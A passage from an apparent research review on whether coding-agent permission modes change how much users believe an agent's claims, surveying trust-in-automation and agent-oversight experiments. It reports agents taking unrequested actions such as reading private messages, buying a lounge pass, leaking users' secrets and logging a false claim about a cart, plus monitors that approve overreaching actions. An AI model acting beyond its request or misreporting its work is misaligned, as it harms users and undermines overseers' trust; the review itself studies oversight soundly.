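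The AutonoDrive group was more likely to believe that the car could respond to hazards such as a construction worker in the road, although they had been explicitly told in training that it couldn't. On a 31-mile drive, these drivers kept their hands off the wheel for longer and were more likely to take at least five seconds to respond when the system unexpectedly handed back control. After about half an hour of driving, many of the differences in belief persisted and some had grown. The experiment can't isolate the effect of the name, because the name and the emphasis of the training changed together.

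In December 2025, the California DMV found that Tesla had broken state law by misleadingly using terms including "Autopilot" (*Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026).

The surveys and the experiment measured beliefs about capability, not honesty. Nobody asked the drivers whether they would believe a message from the car. If permission modes work like driving systems, a developer who sees the words "Auto mode" may think the agent is more skilled than she otherwise would. She might then believe its claim about the discounts more readily, because getting them right takes skill, but she would have no new reason to think it had read the licence before describing it.

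### Wrong advice from language models

The aids in the older experiments gave short, fixed messages. A language model can explain its answer and argue for it, and recent experiments have tested whether people notice when that answer is wrong.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. Futurism's *Just Giving Up* reports that in one of their experiments, with 359 participants, people followed the AI's correct advice 92.7% of the time and its wrong advice 79.8% of the time. Those figures cover only the times when people used the chatbot, so they leave out anyone who preferred to work out the answer alone.

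Another of their experiments tested whether people would resist wrong advice if they had more reason to. Half of the 450 participants could earn a 20-cent bonus and learned immediately whether each answer was right. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender study finds* reports that this raised the rate at which people rejected wrong advice from 20% to 42%. Under the checking rule, the bonus increases the loss from relying on a false claim, and the feedback helps people better estimate how often claims are false. Participants received both together, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. Across the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to surrender, but this correlation can't establish that trust was the cause.

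Following wrong advice can be reasonable. Jones and colleagues chose questions that people find hard. When they tested the questions on 90 students, the average score was 47%, slightly worse than guessing between the two possible answers. A student who does no better than chance has little to lose by deferring to an assistant she has no reason to doubt. If nobody then tells her whether the answers were right, she can hardly be blamed for continuing to defer.

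False arguments were nearly as persuasive as true ones. Arguing for the truth gave the assistant an advantage only when people started out very confident in their own answers, so reading an explanation closely was a poor substitute for checking it against something else. In the fourth experiment, where students did learn the correct answers, they relied on advice from a language model 83% of the time and on advice from another person 65% of the time. A developer who asks an agent to explain why the licence permits commercial use may come away more convinced without having any better evidence.

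People can do worse by judging AI advice for themselves than by accepting all of it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right 75% of the time. They rejected 39% of the wrong advice and 28% of the correct advice, so they were right at most 64% of the time, compared with 75% if they had accepted everything. Their 61% acceptance rate for wrong advice, taken alone, would suggest that they were too trusting, but they lost more accuracy by rejecting correct advice than they gained by rejecting wrong advice.

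The participants had to rely on judgement, though, and verification can be far more accurate than judgement. Someone who opens a test log, for example, will rarely reject a true report that the tests passed. It can be sensible to second-guess a system less when you have only a hunch that it's wrong, but skipping the log is hard to defend if the claim matters and the log takes seconds to read.

In the same study, a change in presentation made people accept more advice without making them better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. With one version of the interface, participants accepted 68% of correct advice and rejected 44% of wrong advice. With another, they accepted 77% of correct advice but rejected only 35% of wrong advice. An experiment on permission modes would need to measure both rates. If auto-approve made users more likely to accept both true and false claims, it would have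 changed how willing they are to agree, and the harm would depend on how often the agent was wrong and how serious its errors were.

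## Experiments on whether trust carries over from one function to another

A single coding agent may edit files, run tests and answer questions about licences, and its user has to decide how much to rely on its record at one job when judging the others. Users with component-specific trust judge each function on its own record, while those with system-wide trust treat the functions as one, so a month of clean edits would also make them more likely to believe the agent's next claim about a licence.

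### One faulty part among several

The earliest experiments found that trust was component-specific. In studies published in 1992 and 1994, Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, each of which they could control by hand or leave to automation. One subsystem occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same.

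Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, used a similar simulation and found a pattern that fits coding agents more closely. Operators who came to distrust one function of an automatic component also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in a separate component of the same plant. A coding agent has one name and one chat window, so its user probably sees it as a single component with many functions. If so, trust should spread between those functions. But the finding may not be reliable. FORRT's entry for the study in a database of replications lists one attempt to repeat it, in 2021, and classes it as failed. It is unclear whether the failure applies to the result about distrust spreading.

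Later experiments with gauges found that distrust spread even between separate aids. In *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (Keller and Rice, 2009), people flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults, each with an automated aid that was right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time. An unreliable aid on one gauge lowered trust in a perfect aid on the other.

With two gauges, the faulty aid is half of the system, so later experiments added more gauges. Rice and Geels (2010) used four, with three perfect aids and one imperfect one, and gave people no other task, but distrust still spread. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) also used four gauges. Giving people information and feedback about the aids improved their overall performance, but they still mostly agreed or disagreed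 with the aids as though the four were one system. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was right 70% of the time, and distrust of it spread to the other seven, which never erred. It spread further when the faulty aid raised false alarms than when it missed real faults, perhaps because people notice the false statement in a false alarm, whereas an aid that misses a fault gives no signal.

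Estimating how much trust people lose in the reliable parts is harder. Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016), in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, asked 94 Americans to imagine a flight. Some read that an automation failure had released the oxygen masks by mistake. Everyone then rated their trust in the mask system and in four other devices, including the autopilot and the video screen at their seat. In a second study, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, which for some had a faulty low-fuel light. The failure had a large effect on trust in both studies (partial η² of 0.37 and 0.33, where 0 means no effect and 1 means that the failure explains all the variation not due to other factors). But these figures average over all five devices, including the broken one, and the loss of trust differed between devices. If people lost the most trust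 in the broken device, as seems likely, the figures overstate how much they lost in the others.

System-wide trust is not always a mistake. If a rental car has a broken warning light, the whole car may be badly maintained, in which case its brakes deserve some suspicion too. Similarly, the same language model writes a coding agent's edits and its sentences about licences, so a user who finds it careless with one has some reason to expect carelessness with the other.

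Lopez and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the plant and gauge experiments produced different results. Lee and Moray's operators came back over several days, whereas most later participants were students who used the system briefly. Many later participants also had a hard task, a second task or a time limit, which may have left them little freedom to treat each aid differently. Rice and Geels's participants had no second task, which is some evidence against the second explanation. If experience explains the difference, a developer who has used an agent every day for a year should be better at judging its functions separately than someone in their first week.

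### A smart home with one voice or four

Lopez and colleagues also ran their own experiment to test whether people separate a system's functions more when each function seems to be a different agent. Their 82 student participants used a simulated phone app to set the lights in four rooms. For each room, they could move a slider themselves or hand the job to a voice assistant. Half had one assistant for the whole house, and the other half had four, each with its own name and voice.

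Everything worked for the first 12 rounds. For the next 48, the living-room lighting worked 60% of the time, while the automation in the other three rooms still worked every time. Participants rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100 after each block.

| | Before the fault | After the fault |
|---|---|---|
| **One voice** | | |
| Trust in the living room | 47 | 21 |
| Trust in the other rooms (average) | 46 | 65 |
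| Living-room jobs handed over | 35% | 28% |
| Other jobs handed over (average) | 34% | 51% |
| **Four voices** | | |
| Trust in the living room | 45 | 24 |
| Trust in the other rooms (average) | 45 | 42 |
| Living-room jobs handed over | 35% | 22% |
| Other jobs handed over (average) | 36% | 35% |

With four voices, trust fell only for the living room, and the small changes elsewhere were not statistically significant. With one voice, trust changed for every room, rising by about 19 points in the three working rooms. This is the opposite of what happened with the gauges. Lopez and colleagues count this result as system-wide trust because a fault in one room coincided with changed opinions of the others. But these participants hardly treated the house as a single unit, since they ended up trusting the bedroom three times as much as the living room.

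People's behaviour was more specific than what they said. Both groups handed over fewer living-room jobs once the fault began, and the number of voices didn't significantly affect use. On average, people with a single voice began handing over more of the jobs in the other rooms, while people with four voices didn't, but with so few participants and such varied behaviour, this difference could be due to chance.

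It isn't clear why trust rose. A reliable room may look better beside a faulty one, as an earlier study of paired aids found. Or people's trust may still have been rising to match the room's reliability, since their average trust after 12 faultless rounds was still below 50. Lopez and colleagues consider this second explanation but prefer their own. The second explanation doesn't account for why the four-voice group, which saw rooms work equally well, gained no trust.

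The assistant's honesty might explain this. Whenever the living-room lights failed, the assistant said that it had failed to adjust them correctly. With one voice, people heard the same assistant admit failures in the living room and report success in the other rooms, which could have made its reports of success more believable. With four voices, only the living-room assistant ever admitted a failure. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, the experiment is less about whether people generalise an assistant's competence from room to room than about how they come to see a voice as honest.

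### One AI with three jobs

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) describes an experiment in which 240 American adults had an AI system's help with three tasks. The system's answers were scripted so that it was right about grammar errors 30% of the time, one-day travel plans 60% of the time and questions about pictures 90% of the time. Each person did ten rounds of each task, with the tasks in random order.

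Before each task, people estimated how likely the AI was to be right. In each round they either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one, and gave a new estimate. Someone whose estimate was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task about 3 points higher in the main analysis, and about 4 points higher in a simpler analysis. A 10-point higher estimate also went with roughly 20% higher odds of letting the AI answer the next question.

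Within a task, people learned in the right direction but slowly. Biswas and colleagues compared them with an ideal learner who follows Bayes' rule, for whom each answer changes the estimate by

(outcome − belief) / (n + t)

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, t is the number of answers seen so far, and n is the weight of the person's starting belief, measured in answers. Suppose someone starts at 60% and gives that belief the weight of nine answers. If the AI's first answer is right, the estimate should rise by 0.4/10, or 4 points. People typically moved about half as far as the rule required. Biswas and colleagues had worked out n by asking people beforehand how one right or wrong answer would change their minds, so people also learned more slowly than their own predictions implied.

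The 3-to-4-point figure does not show that experience with one task changed expectations of the next. Some people are more optimistic about AI, and they will give high estimates at the end of one task and at the start of another even if they learn nothing in between. These differences in optimism were large. Each extra point on a five-point scale of general willingness to trust automation went with a starting estimate about 8 points higher.

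An analysis in the paper's appendix removes stable differences between people by comparing each person only with themselves. The carry-over then shrinks to 0.4 points for every 10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This figure is probably too low. The analysis relates the change in a person's starting estimates from the second task to the third to the change in their final estimates from the first task to the second. Someone who happens to start the second task with a high guess will tend to finish it high too, but the same high guess makes their starting estimate for the third task look like a drop. With only two starting estimates per person, this can hide a real carry-over.

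The random order of the tasks gives better evidence, because a person's optimism can't affect which task comes first. Another analysis in the appendix found that people started a task 0.9 points higher for every 10 points of accuracy in the task before. Someone who had just watched the AI get 90% right would start about 5 points higher than someone who had watched it get 30% right. The picture questions were always the accurate task and the grammar questions always the inaccurate one, so the difference could partly reflect the kind of task rather than its accuracy. Still, this is decent evidence that experience carries over between unrelated jobs, though by much less than the main result suggests at first glance.

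Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because, in their view, a rational user would start afresh with each new task. That standard seems too strict. The participants knew they were dealing with one AI and had no reason to think its accuracy at one task was completely unrelated to its accuracy at another. A 5-point adjustment after such a large difference in performance could be sensible.

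### Why ratings can differ by task

Another experiment seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science students do five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's computer. The students rated the agent after each task on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Trust | Wanted the agent to ask first | Wanted to check the result |
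|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 | 3.45 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 | 3.80 |
| Recommend an internship | 3.95 | 2.50 | 3.65 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 3.80 | 2.40 | 3.35 |

Trust was lowest for the email, which the agent sent without showing a preview. All 20 students raised this in their comments. One wanted a safeguard even though they had told the agent to send the message once it was written. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people calibrate trust to the task rather than the agent. The assignment check had higher stakes but didn't have the same effect, so they suggest that trust drops when an action is irreversible and visible to others. The email also had the lowest rating for success, at 3.70 compared with at least 4.30 for the other tasks,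 so some of the lost trust may reflect a poorer result.

The last column is more relevant to belief. The students had a much stronger wish to be asked first for the email, but their wish to check the result did not differ significantly between tasks. Twenty people are too few to rule out a moderate difference, but the ratings fit the view that wanting control over an action is separate from doubting the agent's output.

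Trust can vary by task and still carry over between tasks. Suppose one student rates their trust in the agent 5 for finding files and 4 for sending email, and another gives it a 3 and a 2. Both trust it one point less with email, but the first student trusts it two points more than the second on both tasks. A bad experience with files could lower both of the first student's ratings and leave the one-point gap between those ratings unchanged. Pochampally and colleagues measured the gaps between tasks, whereas Biswas and colleagues asked whether the general level of trust carries over from one task to the next.

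A user's belief in a claim can be thought of as a general expectation of the agent plus an adjustment for the kind of claim. A developer might believe 90% of what the agent says about its edits and 60% of what it says about licences. If clean edits raise her belief about edits to 95%, and three-tenths of that rise carries over, her belief about licences rises to 61.5%. She still doubts the agent far more on licences and, if asked, would say that she judges each task separately. Pochampally and colleagues suggest something similar, that beliefs about competence may carry over while the wish for control depends on the task, but their experiment did not test this.

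### Failure teaches more than success

Most of the older experiments introduced a fault and measured the drop in trust, whereas the worry about auto-approve is that trust rises when nothing goes wrong. The formula for the ideal learner shows why the two effects can differ in size without any bias. Suppose the developer believes that 95% of the agent's edits are sound and gives that belief the weight of 19 edits. One bad edit should lower her estimate by 4.75 points, while one good edit should raise it by only a quarter of a point, because she expected it to be good. A hundred clean edits in a row would bring her to about 99%, a gain of 4 points.

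If three-tenths of that gain carried over, her belief in the licence claim would rise by little more than 1 point. A developer who first believed that only 60% of edits were sound would reach about 94% after the same hundred edits, and her belief in the licence claim could rise by 10 points. That would matter, since a 4-point change in her estimate was enough to stop the developer from testing her discounts. System-wide trust should therefore raise belief most among people who began as sceptics, because enthusiasts start too high to gain much. These figures are probably upper limits, because the three-tenths comes from the analysis that doesn't fully separate carry-over from stable optimism.

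The experiments partly support this asymmetry. Operators in Muir and Moray's study lost trust at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's output, but otherwise their trust changed very little with experience. In the smart-home experiment, average trust was below the middle of the scale even after a dozen perfect rounds.

Biswas and colleagues' figures complicate this a little. People who did the picture questions second, after a less accurate task, started about 6 points above where they had finished that task. People who did grammar second, after a more accurate task, started less than 3 points below, which could be chance. Bad impressions may therefore fade between tasks while good ones persist. Alternatively, people may have finished the more accurate tasks close to their usual opinion of AI, so there was little change to reverse.

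An experiment on whether success raises trust needs a control group that has seen none of the assistant's edits. If participants who watched ten clean edits believed the assistant's claim about a licence more than participants who watched ten faulty ones, the difference could be entirely due to the faulty edits lowering trust. Comparing the clean-edit group with the control group would show whether clean edits raise trust. That comparison is the relevant one for most developers who turn on auto-approve, because they resemble the clean-edit group.

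### From actions to statements

For trust in an agent's edits to extend to its claims about licences, it must also carry over from what the agent does to what it says. The gauge aids and the AI in Biswas and colleagues' experiment only gave warnings or answers, so their track records and the later judgements both concerned what they said. The smart-home assistant did act, but participants rated how accurately it would adjust the lights, not whether they would believe it on another subject.

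Trust probably carries over less when the tasks are less alike. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which trust transferred more strongly between similar tasks. This fits the earlier prediction that a user who generalises from clean edits would come to trust licence claims last.

In Sun and colleagues' own surveys, with nearly 3,000 responses from China and the United States, answers about an AI's competence formed one group and answers about its benevolence and integrity formed another. This suggests another obstacle to trust carrying over, since a person can come to think an agent more capable without thinking it more honest, although the two opinions may still influence each other. Muir and Moray's operators based their trust mainly on how competent the automation seemed, and clean edits are evidence of competence.

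The developer could still find the licence claim more believable because of the agent's competence alone, since she may reason that an agent this good at programming probably knows which licence a popular library has. An experimenter who asked only whether she believed the claim would mistake this for a change in how honest she expects the agent to be. To distinguish the two, the experimenter would also have to ask whether she thinks the agent checked.

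Evidence about an agent's honesty comes from comparing its reports with what it did. Eight of the 20 students in Pochampally and colleagues' study were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule file to their folder, and one complained that it had "failed to mention" this. A user notices such an omission only if she sees both the action and the report. She can hardly avoid comparing them under manual approval, but in auto mode she has to make a point of checking. If an agent reports its edits faithfully, and integrity is the part of trust that carries over most easily to other subjects, manual approval could give her better grounds than auto mode for believing what the agent says about the licence.

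## Experiments that vary how an AI agent gets approval

Manual approval can give a developer better grounds for believing an agent's report only if she reads the approval prompts. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 have tested people's oversight of AI agents, most by changing how the agent gets approval. Some measured which actions people approved, and some measured general trust in the agent. Very few measured whether people believed a particular result was right.

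### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest of these studies. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers to work in a test environment. They knew that they were in a coding study and were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a plainly dangerous command. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no harm.

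The testers stopped the command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0%, including 800 that a tester had approved. Testers stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed, so adding their review to the classifier's would have raised the share of blocked commands to just 89.6%. Both allowed the remaining 110.

Testers also did worse later in a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early but about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue or habit is the obvious explanation, but the testers who saw a dangerous command late may also have been less careful from the start, because people who click through prompts quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized the timing.

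The 13.6% rate may not apply to developers in general. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a destructive command would have done them little or no harm. Under the checking rule, someone with so little to lose has hardly any reason to read a prompt. A developer who could lose their own invoices might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

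Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study in the post announcing auto mode as the new default for several of its plans and used the figures to justify the change. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show how often testers or the classifier would have stopped a safe one, and a reviewer that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% figure also doesn't apply to every kind of bad action. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) reports that the checkers in three widely used coding agents wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions that went beyond the user's request.

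The study measured only approval of an action. It compared people with a model, and no tester worked in auto mode, so it can't show whether auto mode changes what people believe. But it weakens the case that manual approval keeps users informed. A developer who approves her sixtieth prompt without reading it knows little more about the agent's work than she would in auto mode. She may even trust its report more than she should, if clicking "yes" sixty times makes her feel that she supervised the work.

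### Approving what nobody asked for

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three approval designs with 113 people without software backgrounds. Each participant supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, from sorting the morning's email to getting to the airport. Eleven actions were part of the day's tasks. The other seven went beyond those tasks and included reading the user's private messages, buying a $25 airport lounge pass and posting publicly that the user was travelling.

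One group approved or refused every action. In the second group, a model reviewed the actions first, allowing eight and referring ten to the participant, including all seven that nobody had requested. The third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model reviews first | Own standing rules |
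|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |
| Unrequested actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Unrequested actions approved when the user was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

People with their own rules blocked the smallest share of unrequested actions. After adjustment, their share was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of people who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than that of people with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). The second difference was no longer statistically reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons.

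Nineteen of the 35 people in the rules group were not randomly assigned, because they joined late, when Yan was recruiting only for that group. Excluding them slightly increases the differences, to 25.0 and 19.0 points, so they can't explain the result.

The rules protected participants so little because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which postponed the decision. In this group, 148 unrequested actions went ahead. Participants approved 133 of them when prompted, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

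The approval rates in the last row of the table suggest, but don't establish, that setting rules makes people careless. Everyone in the first two groups decided on all seven unrequested actions, while people in the third group decided only on those that their own "ask" rules sent back to them. Ten of the 35 had chosen "never" for private information, so the people most opposed to an assistant reading their messages were not asked about it, and their refusals are missing from the 66.8%.

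A rough correction assumes that people would have refused the 31 actions their "never" rules blocked and approved the 15 their "allow" rules let through. The rules group's approval rate would then be 148 out of 245, or 60.4%. On that assumption, the decisions settled by rules account for only about 6 points of the 26-point gap between this group and the people who were asked about every action. The rest could come from setting the rules or from some other feature of the design. The smaller number of prompts is an unlikely cause, because the automated-review group saw even fewer and approved a much smaller share of them.

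The comparison between the first two groups doesn't have this problem and is more relevant to permission modes. Automated review raised the approval rate by about 6 points, which could be due to chance. But the model referred every unrequested action to the participant. In Claude Code's auto mode, refusals normally go back to the agent, so users would have made far fewer of these decisions themselves.

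Yan also measured approval of actions. Among participants who were asked to approve each action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, though nobody had asked it to. The prompts described the actions accurately, so a participant could approve one without believing anything false. Some people may have welcomed the extra help.

Afterwards, participants rated things like effort, understanding and how much control they felt they had, but not the assistant's honesty. The group with their own rules let through the most unrequested actions, but none of their ratings, including those for control, differed reliably from the other two groups' ratings.

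### Trust in an agent that acts alone

Only one of these experiments compares approval of every action with full autonomy and also uses a trust scale that mentions honesty. In *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 450 Americans used an agent that spoke for them in a group chat with simulated colleagues or relatives. Beforehand, participants gave real information about themselves, including facts they wouldn't want those people to know.

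A third of the participants had to approve or edit each message before the agent sent it. Another third could only watch as the agent sent its messages. For the rest, the agent sent messages by itself but asked first if a second model detected sensitive information. Zhang and colleagues also varied the information the agent could access, which was everything the participant had written, only the parts that weren't sensitive, or nothing. This made nine groups of 50.

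The trust scale had twelve statements, each rated from 1 to 7. Some were about honesty, such as whether the agent was deceptive or had integrity, and others were about reliability, security or familiarity. The table, calculated from the published regression, shows how much trust changed compared with when users approved every message.

| What the agent knew | Asks only about sensitive messages | Never asks |
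|---|---|---|
| Everything, including secrets | +0.49 | −0.09 |
| Only information that wasn't sensitive | −0.23 | −0.02 |
| Nothing | −0.10 | −0.32 |

Only the first figure, +0.49, is clearly different from zero. The paper's summary claim that risk-dependent autonomy raises trust therefore holds only where the agent knew the participant's secrets. In those groups, every participant's agent put at least one secret into a message. An agent that stops to ask about such a message lets its user remove the secret, which is a sensible reason to trust it more.

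Full autonomy didn't raise trust in any row. The bottom two rows are the better test of whether a freer setting raises trust, because the agent in them had no secrets to leak and so came closer to a clean record. People who watched this agent act alone trusted it no more than people who approved each message. This is evidence against a large general effect, but each comparison involves only about 100 people and has a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points, so a small rise in trust could easily have gone undetected.

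The experiment also leaves out some ways a permission mode might affect belief. Participants didn't choose how much autonomy the agent had, so they had no choice to justify. They saw it send only five messages, whereas a developer may watch hundreds of edits go through. The scale also combines honesty with other qualities, so a change in one could hide a change in another. For instance, a user might find an autonomous agent more capable but also more underhanded, and give it the same total score as a less autonomous one.

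Zhang and colleagues also asked whether people thought the agent's messages contained sensitive information. Among participants whose agent knew their secrets, 68% noticed a leak if the agent asked for approval selectively, 62% if they approved every message, and 58% if they only watched. The paper presents the 68% as an improvement, but each group had only 50 people, so the percentages represent 34, 31 and 29 people. Differences this small could well be due to chance.

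The last two figures are more informative because they are so close. People who had to approve every message were barely better at noticing leaks than people who could do nothing about them. Nineteen of the 50 who approved every message overlooked something they had listed as private themselves. This result is about what people noticed rather than what they believed, but it fits the testers' failure to notice dangerous commands, since requiring a click doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the text above it.

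Other ways of organising oversight give mixed results on trust. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), 48 people supervised agents on live websites using four strategies. The strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than how well they could correct them. No strategy was best on every rating, and the differences in trust depended on the context.

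### Belief in a particular result

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) came closest to measuring belief in a claim. Its 248 participants used an assistant built on GPT-3.5 for six simulated tasks, such as exchanging currency, booking flights and setting alarms. The assistant wrote a plan, then carried it out in steps.

Half the participants could edit the plan, while the others had to accept it. Separately, half oversaw the plan's execution and could approve each proposed action, ask for a different one or specify one themselves. For the other half, the plan ran automatically. Participants were randomly assigned to one of the four combinations, with 60 to 64 people in each.

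The experiment measured general trust with a questionnaire on topics such as the assistant's competence and its developers' intentions. Neither kind of involvement made a significant difference. Trust in the assistant averaged 3.52 on a five-point scale.

Participants also answered yes or no to whether they trusted that the execution process could provide a correct outcome for each task. He and colleagues counted trust as calibrated if a participant answered yes and the outcome was correct, or answered no and it was wrong. The rate of calibrated trust was almost identical across the four groups, at between 64% and 66%.

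Calibration alone can't show whether one group believed more of an agent's results than another. If half of the results are right, someone who believes all of them is correct half the time, and so is someone who believes none of them. A permission mode could therefore make people much more willing to believe the agent without changing this score.

One task avoids this problem. Participants asked the assistant to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The assistant's plan put both transactions into one step, and the assistant carried out only one of them. Every participant who couldn't edit the plan therefore got a wrong outcome, so the calibration score is the share who said they didn't trust it. That share was 48% among people who had let the execution run automatically and 44% among those who had overseen each action.

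So approving the steps did not make people less likely to trust a false result. The experiment assigned people at random and is probably the most direct evidence available on the report's question, but it included only one task and 127 people. The margin of error is about 17 points, so automatic execution could have raised belief in the false result by as much as 13 points or lowered it by as much as 21.

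The task also shows a limit of manual approval. Users see prompts only for actions the agent proposes, not for ones it forgets. Each step looked reasonable, and the mistake was a missing transaction. Similarly, if a coding agent never runs the tests, its user sees no prompt for a test command. She has to notice that it's missing, which is harder than spotting a bad command on the screen.

People trusted the assistant's plans even more readily. In three of the six tasks, experts judged the original plan to be flawed, yet between 79% and 97% of the participants who couldn't edit the plan trusted that it could produce a correct outcome. In one of those tasks, a credit card payment, the assistant reached the right outcome 78% of the time when everything ran automatically, so trusting that plan was reasonable, though He and colleagues counted that trust as poor calibration.

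People were most confident when both planning and execution ran automatically, but they had no better grounds for confidence, since their trust was no better calibrated. Those who oversaw the execution were significantly less confident about that stage, perhaps because having to approve or correct each action reminded them how much could go wrong. But the paper interprets these ratings as people's confidence in their own decisions, so they don't measure how honest people expected the assistant to be.

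These results came from an assistant that completed only 52% of its tasks correctly. Current agents fail far less often, and their failures may be harder to notice. In an experiment with a modern coding agent, every group could therefore trust the agent more, and the gap in trust between groups could be different.

People who follow an agent's actions through its log can still be misled if the log is wrong. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, with 12 participants each, that varied how a web-browsing agent displayed its work, not how it got approval. In the first study, one participant asked for a pizza and added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

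The participant believed a false claim that the agent made about its own work. A log that the agent writes contains only more of its claims, so the participant would have had to look at the cart to verify the claim about its work.

In the last of the three studies, a new display listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants found errors faster with it, but their final accuracy hardly changed. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident that the agent was right than with the old display. With 12 participants, this estimate is very imprecise, but it raises the possibility that a setting could make users more certain of false claims without making them more likely to accept them. A yes-or-no question would not detect that change.

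### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to permission modes and then measured whether they believed the agent's claims. This is partly because researchers have studied code review and permissions separately. Wu and colleagues point out that research on code review looks at how developers check code, while research on permissions looks at how users respond to prompts, mostly outside software development. Neither field directly addresses how prompts affect whether users believe an agent's report.

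Recent work on permissions still focuses mainly on improving the prompts. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, describe systems that predict a user's decisions, as well as an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm actions partway through a task rather than at the end. They also note that little is known about how developers decide on individual requests. Pochampally and colleagues asked participants about both trust and the wish to check results, but all of them used the same agent under the same arrangement.

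Researchers could build the missing experiment largely from existing parts. An agent would do the same work on the invoice program for every participant and end with the same report, which would contain true and false claims of all four kinds. One group would approve each action, a second would watch the actions without having to decide on them, and a third would see only the report. Participants would then estimate how likely each claim is to be true and how likely it is that the agent checked it.

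Comparing the first two groups would isolate the effect of making decisions, and comparing the last two would isolate the effect of seeing the actions. An ordinary comparison of manual approval with auto mode mixes these effects. If the first group believed the licence claim less than the second did, the act of approving would have made the first group more sceptical, since neither group had seen evidence about the licence.

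A further group would have to choose its own mode, to test whether people justify their choice to delegate. But people who choose auto-approve may have trusted the agent more to begin with. The experimenter could therefore measure everyone's expectations first, let them choose a mode, and then overrule half of them at random. Among those who chose auto-approve, any later difference between those who got it and those who didn't would be due to the mode.

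The experiment would have to be much larger than most of those above. If half of the users in one mode believe a particular false claim, detecting a rise to 60% in another mode takes about 385 people per group, assuming the usual 80% chance of finding a real effect. Detecting a rise to 54% takes about 2,400 per group. Asking each person about several claims would reduce the number of people needed, but participants who discover one false claim may start to doubt all the others.

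## Usage records and surveys of people who use coding agents

The companies that make coding agents already have records of far more people than the missing experiment would need. These records come from real projects, where users have something to lose, and they show which actions users approved, refused or interrupted, but not what users believed. Most users also ended up in their automation mode for reasons that may affect how much they believe an agent.

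### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes Claude Code sessions from late 2025 and early 2026, when the product asked users to approve actions unless they changed the settings. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for new users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from a user's message to the point where the agent stops.

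Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise the agent. New users check actions beforehand, while experienced users watch the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, supplying missing technical context or a correction, fits this account. It made up 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions that Claude sorted by reason. But another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone.

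The other explanation for the higher interruption rate under auto-approve is that users object as often as before but have to do it differently. Under manual approval, a developer who dislikes the agent's next step can refuse it at the prompt. Auto-approve removes the prompt, so she has to interrupt the agent instead, and interruptions rise even though she is supervising no more closely.

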